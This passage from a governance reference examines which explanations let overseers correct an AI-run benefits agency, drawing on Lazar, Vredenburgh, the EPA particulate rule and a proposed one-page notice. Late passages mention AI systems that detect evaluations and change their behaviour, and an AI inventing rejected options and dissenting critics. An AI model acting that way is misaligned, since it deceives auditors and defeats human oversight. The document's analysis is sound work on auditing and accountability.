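| Legal ground | The provision that permits one decision | "We refused your claim under section 12 because your evidence does not show that you meet the disability test." |
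| Deciding factor | A fact that would have changed one decision | "We would have paid this claim if your doctor's report had been less than six months old." |
| General rule | The standard for every case of a type | "We do not accept medical reports more than six months old." |
| Aim and trade-off | The purpose, and what the agency gives up for it | "To prevent one wrongful payment, we will make 40 eligible people wait three weeks longer." |
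| Dated forecast | The results the agency expects by a certain day | "By 1 September the rule will prevent 90 wrongful payments a month and wrongly refuse no more than 10 eligible people." |
| Alternatives and dissent | The options the agency rejected, and who disagreed | "We considered telephoning doctors about old reports but judged it too slow. Two of our three examiners disagreed." |
| Notice of change | What will be different about the system, and when | "On 1 March, version 14 will replace version 13 and begin to apply the six-month rule." |
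| Technical account | How the model works and how its developers built it | "The system is a language model that the contractor trained further on 400,000 past decisions." |

### How the kinds compare

Four questions help separate the reasons that support correction from those that don't. Can an overseer compare the reason with earlier and later ones? Can she check it without the agency's help? Does it name something she can change or have someone else change? Is it hard to fake? The questions are this reference's own synthesis of the arguments about baselines, cheap talk, faithfulness and authority. Nobody has tested them as a scale, and another reader might reasonably answer some of them differently.

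| Kind of reason | Comparable over time | Checkable without the agency | Names something to change | Hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Deciding factor | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| General rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Aim and trade-off | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dated forecast | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Alternatives and dissent | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
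| Notice of change | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Technical account | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Citing the legal ground does little to support correction, because a tribunal can confirm that the ground justifies a refusal without learning whether it caused the refusal. Naming the deciding factor is more useful because people can test it. A claimant can send in a newer report and see whether the agency now pays, and a legal aid office can collect the results from many clients. An auditor with access to the system can go further and rerun the claim.

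Outsiders can test a general rule in a similar way, because a single payment on an eight-month-old report contradicts it. But no number of letters or notices could prove that the agency publishes all its rules or announces every change. If refusals jump in a month when the agency announced no change, an auditor knows to ask why, but she could miss a small unannounced change.

An agency can misstate the trade-off it makes. It might claim to delay 40 people for each wrongful payment it prevents when the real figure is 200, and outsiders would need the agency's own data to find out. The statement is still useful because it is the only one of the eight that shows legislators the choice they delegated.

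Forecasts are the hardest reasons to fake, because events eventually show whether they were right. Suppose the agency predicts that at least 90 of the 100 people it refuses each month under the six-month rule will be ineligible. Independent doctors examine 20 of them, chosen at random, and find that eight are eligible. If the forecast was right, a result that bad would occur less than one time in 2,000. The auditor needs the agency's list of claimants to arrange this check, but she doesn't need to believe its account of why it refused them. The check works even if an AI system wrote the forecast in seconds.

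An agency could protect itself by making a safe prediction, such as between 0 and 100 wrongful refusals. A legislature can refuse to accept a range that wide. It can also require the agency to state the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same sentence. If the agency then overstates the harm to be sure of meeting its forecast, it makes the rule harder to defend at the start.

A failed forecast shows that something is wrong but not what. An overseer can mostly fix this by tying each forecast to one rule or one version change, so that if the forecast for version 14 fails, she knows to examine that version first. She can also set a consequence in advance, for example that the six-month rule lapses if doctors find more than 20 wrongful refusals a month. The director would then have to defend keeping the rule, instead of its critics having to force her to drop it.

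### What the powerful owe citizens

The technical account does poorly on these questions, although it is what many people mean when they ask for explainable AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that citizens can manage without it.

Lazar defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options or attitudes. In his view, using power for good ends doesn't fully justify it, because it still threatens people's freedom, their standing as equals and their ability to govern themselves together. Those who hold power must also use it within known limits and by fair procedures, which he calls procedural legitimacy. And they must be the right people to use it, which he calls proper authority. In a democracy, this means citizens have authorised them.

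He derives a publicity requirement from this, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the powerful meet both conditions. People can't hold officials to limits if they can't tell when officials exceed them. Authorisation also resembles consent, which counts for little if the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to.

Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She may be one of the 100, but she can't prove it and nobody can check. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give its constables authority and failed.

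He argues that the powerful therefore owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, not only to the person a decision affects. A claimant whom the agency rightly refused may have little to complain about, but everyone else still has a complaint if the agency used a power that nobody gave it. So the agency has to be able to explain its decisions when citizens or their representatives ask, but it doesn't have to explain each one as it makes it. It can often give these explanations for the system as a whole.

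His list of what such explanations should contain is mostly about the institution. Citizens need to know which rules the system applied, whether anyone altered them to suit the software, and what evidence the system used, including its training data. They need to know whether changing a fact that should be irrelevant, such as a person's race, would have changed the decision, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed it. They also need to know which people caused the outcome, who authorised them, and what value judgements went into the design. He concludes that a technical explanation of how an inscrutable model operates "is not essential".

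In the terms of the table, Lazar favours general rules, deciding factors, and aims and trade-offs. He also asks for a record that traces the authority for a decision back to the voters, which none of the eight specimens contains. His example of online copyright shows why this record matters. Governments have left much of the enforcement to large platforms, which risk liability if they leave pirated material up. The platforms predictably remove too much, in effect rewriting copyright law without anyone's permission. A contractor does the same to the law on disability benefits if it limits how old medical reports can be because having some limit made the software easier to build.

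A decision can meet Lazar's standard without giving an overseer what she needs to correct it. If the director has full authority, adopts the six-month rule in public and applies it to everyone alike, she may satisfy both of his conditions while refusing hundreds of eligible people. Lazar would treat that as a separate failure, concerning the ends for which she used her power. To find it, an overseer needs to know what happened to the people the agency refused, so the overseer needs a forecast and a way to test it.

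Lazar's dismissal of technical accounts also needs a qualification. Someone with technical access has to test whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a decision. Citizens need the result in plain words, but the auditor also needs the technical details behind it.

### What an institution owes a person

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) starts from the individual. In one of her cases, Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools in 2009 and introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poor teachers. The city fired teachers partly because of their scores, and they couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Their colleague Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

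Vredenburgh bases her argument on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives around the rules, and contest mistakes. The need is pressing in institutions that people can't avoid and in which others hold power over them. She adopts a theory on which an interest supports a right if the interest is weighty and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden the right imposes is tolerable. She argues that a right to explanation meets all three conditions.

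The right covers two kinds of explanation. The first gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that a person can object to the rule or to how the agency applied it. The second describes what people generally have to do to get a certain result under the rule, so that she can plan. For example, a claimant would learn that the agency wants recent reports because conditions change, and that people who renew their reports every six months are usually paid.

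Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfairness is not enough on its own. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified and didn't get any of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might discriminate against people with a mental illness and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have that help, and without the employer's reason for using the test, they wouldn't know that there was anything to contest.

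She asks only for a high-level description of the rules, even if it is only approximately true of a complicated system. She doesn't ask for officials' motives, which are hard to establish, or for a detailed history of each decision, which would cost too much. She would also give people free expert help so that they can use these descriptions. For example, when Indiana automated its welfare applications, claimants began to receive notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ring, whereas a caseworker could once have told them which signature was missing.

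An approximate description of the system may be good enough for a claimant but not for an auditor. The six-month rule affects about 1% of the agency's decisions, so a simplified account that matched the system on the other 99% could omit the rule. Vredenburgh partly addresses this problem, because her right forbids procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to satisfy them, at least where the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements. Her free experts would also each see many cases, so they might notice a pattern that the official description missed.

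The person's right to an explanation and the overseer's use of it as a tool overlap most with those experts, and differ elsewhere. An auditor could learn most of what she needs from the deciding factors in 300 of the month's 3,000 refusals, but that would leave 2,700 people without an explanation. If explanation is a right, the agency owes one to each of them, whether or not it helps improve the agency. A forecast for September is very useful to the auditor but doesn't help a woman who needs her benefit in March.

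Lazar accepts that publishing some explanations would help people to cheat, and suggests giving those to elected representatives in private. A committee can use such an explanation to correct the agency, but the claimant, who doesn't see it, can't use it to plan or appeal. So the letter still has to give the legal ground, even though it did so badly in the table, because it tells her what to contest.

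Vredenburgh warns that an explanation of a refusal is useless without a way to appeal the refusal. Even a successful appeal may change only one decision. Abiri proposes that an impartial second look lead to remedies that fix the rule as well as the outcome. With such remedies, one claimant's appeal could correct the agency's rule for everyone.

### Judging the process or the results

An overseer might prefer to judge the agency by its results instead of its explanations. Taylor (2023) recommends something close to this in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, arguing that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and that evaluating outcomes is a better way to get the benefits explanations were supposed to provide.

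Lazar considers a related objection from medicine, that most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. He replies that in medicine, researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Governments that use software often have none of these advantages. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program rates him as dangerous, nobody will learn what he would have done if released.

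The benefits agency falls in between. Doctors can establish whether a refused claimant is disabled, so the agency's overseers can measure results. But a contractor that earns more by recovering money has different interests from the claimant, who has little reason to trust it.

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people are more likely to think carefully and self-critically when they must answer to an audience that cares about how they reach a judgement, rather than whether they reach a particular outcome. A plausible explanation is that outcomes depend partly on luck. People who must answer for a bad result have a motive to defend the choice that led to it, but if they are judged on their method, they can admit that the choice turned out badly.

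This seems to conflict with Prat's finding that watching an expert's actions can do more harm than watching the consequences. But the overseer in his model sees only what the expert decided, not how she weighed the evidence. Prat doesn't model an overseer who asks the expert to explain her reasoning. A director can therefore look closely at an examiner's method without rewarding the examiner for refusing claims.

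The experiments tested individual people, so their findings are more relevant to the director and the contractor's engineers, who choose the rules, than to the AI systems that apply them. An overseer could ask those people how they chose a rule before anyone knows its results, including whether they tested it on old claims and consulted the examiners. She could then judge the AI systems by what happens to claimants.

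How far overseers can judge an agency by its results instead of its process also depends on how many results there are and how soon they arrive. If 10% of an agency's refusals are wrongful and doctors examine only ten refused claimants, chance alone will typically move the measured rate by more than nine percentage points, compared with about one point if they examine 1,000. Overseers have plenty of results to measure when an agency makes thousands of similar decisions a month. But if it sets one national standard every few years, and the effects on health take decades to appear, they have almost none and must rely on how the agency reached its decision.

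### When more reasons make an agency harder to read

Air-pollution standards are of that second type, and Caputo used one of them as his example of the scrutability tax. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in its fine-particle standard. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) lowered the permitted annual average from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. "One number" simplifies a little, because the same rule also dealt with monitoring equipment and the public air quality index.

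The preamble is also only part of the explanation. EPA's *Responses to Significant Comments on the 2023 Proposed Rule* (2024) adds another 158 pages. It paraphrases some of the preamble but describes the preamble as the definitive statement of the rationale. EPA asks readers to consider both documents together with the proposed rule, a scientific assessment and its supplement, and a policy assessment. Because so many people commented, the responses generally don't identify whose comments they answer.

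One exchange shows how explanatory material can accumulate. Some commenters complained that EPA had not explained in enough detail how it reviewed the science. EPA replied that it had already published a separate document solely to explain the process, summarised that document in the preface and executive summary of the scientific assessment, and added an appendix with further detail. It had produced much of this material in response to earlier requests for clarity. Each addition answered a reasonable complaint, but together they gave the next reader four more places to look.

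Caputo blames the way agencies and their regular opponents behave when they expect a lawsuit. Companies that deal with an agency often know which assumptions its analysis depends on, and they attack those assumptions in their comments so they can later tell a court that the agency failed to answer. The agency responds by documenting everything a judge might ask about, and it writes more to avoid losing in court than to be clear. A construction company can afford to take part in this, but the children with asthma who will breathe the air can't. In his account, the result for the public is delay, expense, defensive paperwork and growing distance from its government.

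The federal appeals court that reviewed the rule in June 2026 gave a much shorter account of the same decision, summarising the reasons for the old number and the new one in about three small pages of its opinion. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), an appendix to a petition to the Supreme Court, reprints the opinion in 38 pages and the rule in 860.

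In 2020, according to the court, the head of EPA kept the limit at 12. He stressed the uncertainties in studies of people's health and pointed out that the average pollution level across those studies was 13.5, above the limit. Some of his independent scientific advisers shared his doubts, while others cited recent evidence of harm in places that already met the limit. By 2024, EPA had reviewed newer studies, and its advisers all agreed that 12 was too high. Most recommended a figure between 8 and 10 and the rest between 10 and 11, and a new head of EPA chose 9.

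Anyone can see from this that the evidence, the advice and the person in charge had changed. The record of disagreement is especially useful because a reader of the 2020 decision could learn from it that a lower limit had serious support and what kind of evidence might settle the argument. American law also requires the head of the EPA to explain any important departure from the advisers' recommendations, which gives an overseer an obvious place to start a review.

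The benefits agency could adopt the same practice by writing a paragraph to explain each decision that overrides its human examiners. It should name the examiners, if they agree, because an AI system could invent both a rejected option and a critic who objected to it. A real examiner can say whether the agency reported her view correctly.

The long record had some value. The court rejected challenges from industry and a group of states, who argued among other things that EPA had acted arbitrarily. It also rejected a request to cancel the rule that came from EPA itself, by then under another new head. A thinner record might have made the rule easier to overturn, and specialists need the detail to find mistakes. But a long record for specialists can accompany a short statement that everyone else can use.

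An AI-run agency would have even more incentive to publish the long version, because an AI system would write it. If the benefits agency published 200 pages with each monthly update, it would produce 2,400 pages a year, with the six-month rule probably somewhere in the middle. A legislator's assistant who read a page every two minutes would need 80 hours, or two working weeks, to read them all.

### The smallest useful set

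Two short documents could cover the whole chain from the legislature's purpose to a change of course. The agency would publish a notice before it adopted a rule or changed a system. For the six-month rule, it might read:

> On 1 March, version 14 of our system will replace version 13. It will refuse claims that rest only on a medical report more than six months old. We aim to prevent wrongful payments, and we accept that we will refuse some eligible people as a result. By 1 September we expect to prevent 90 wrongful payments a month and to wrongly refuse no more than 10 people. The director approved this change under section 4 and can restore version 13 within a week.

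The other document would be the letter to each refused claimant:

> We refused your claim under section 12 because your only medical report is eight months old. We would have paid it if the report had been less than six months old. You can appeal to the tribunal by 30 April.

Each part has a different use. The aim and the trade-off let legislators judge whether the agency is still pursuing the purpose they gave it. The general rule shows how the systems settled a question the law left open, and it commits the agency to treating the next old report the same way. The deciding factor in the letter gives the auditor a causal claim to test. She can also compare the forecast with results and use a dated series of notices as a baseline. The notice identifies the version to restore and the person who can restore it.

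Overseers need all of these except the legal ground, which the agency owes to the claimant. Without the forecast, for example, the director could declare the rule a success whatever happened. Without the deciding factor, she could publish an accurate rulebook while the letters gave other reasons, and neither claimants nor the auditor would have a specific statement to challenge.

Rejected alternatives and technical accounts would stay in the file, and the auditor could ask for them. Dissent is the strongest candidate for inclusion in the notice, and one sentence would usually be enough. The EPA case suggests that others would soon ask for further additions. Legislators could limit the notice to one page, so anyone who wanted to add a reason would have to say which one to remove. The agency would still need to keep the change log and the rest of the dossier that Caputo proposes, but nobody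 would have to read them to learn what the agency was doing.

Some failures would get past both documents. An agency could publish 20 rules and leave out the twenty-first. The letters and the auditor's tests might eventually expose the missing rule, but the notices would not. A director could state a respectable aim but have a different one. People who dropped their claims before the agency decided them would receive no letter. And if the legislature had chosen a cruel purpose, the notices would accurately report that the agency was achieving it.

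A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and suggests that disclosure works best when the obstacle is secrecy. Rost's clearest example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. It does little or no better than untrained volunteers, and its maker keeps its method secret, so a court could solve much of the problem by forcing the company to publish it. Disclosure helps much less with a system that can detect an evaluation and change its behaviour. Rost rated the arrangements alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He also can't separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions, because the most capable systems in his sample are subject only to voluntary commitments.

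If he is right, an auditor could rerun the refused claim with a newer report, get a reassuring answer, and still not know how the system treats real claimants. This is the best argument against leaving out technical accounts altogether, because inspecting the model's internal workings might reveal what can't be learned from its answers. Medical examinations of people the agency has refused would also help, since they check decisions the system made when it was not being tested.

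The last sentence of the notice has a different weakness. The agency can write that the director is able to restore version 13 within a week without giving her the power to do it. The auditor could check by picking a week and asking her to restore that version.
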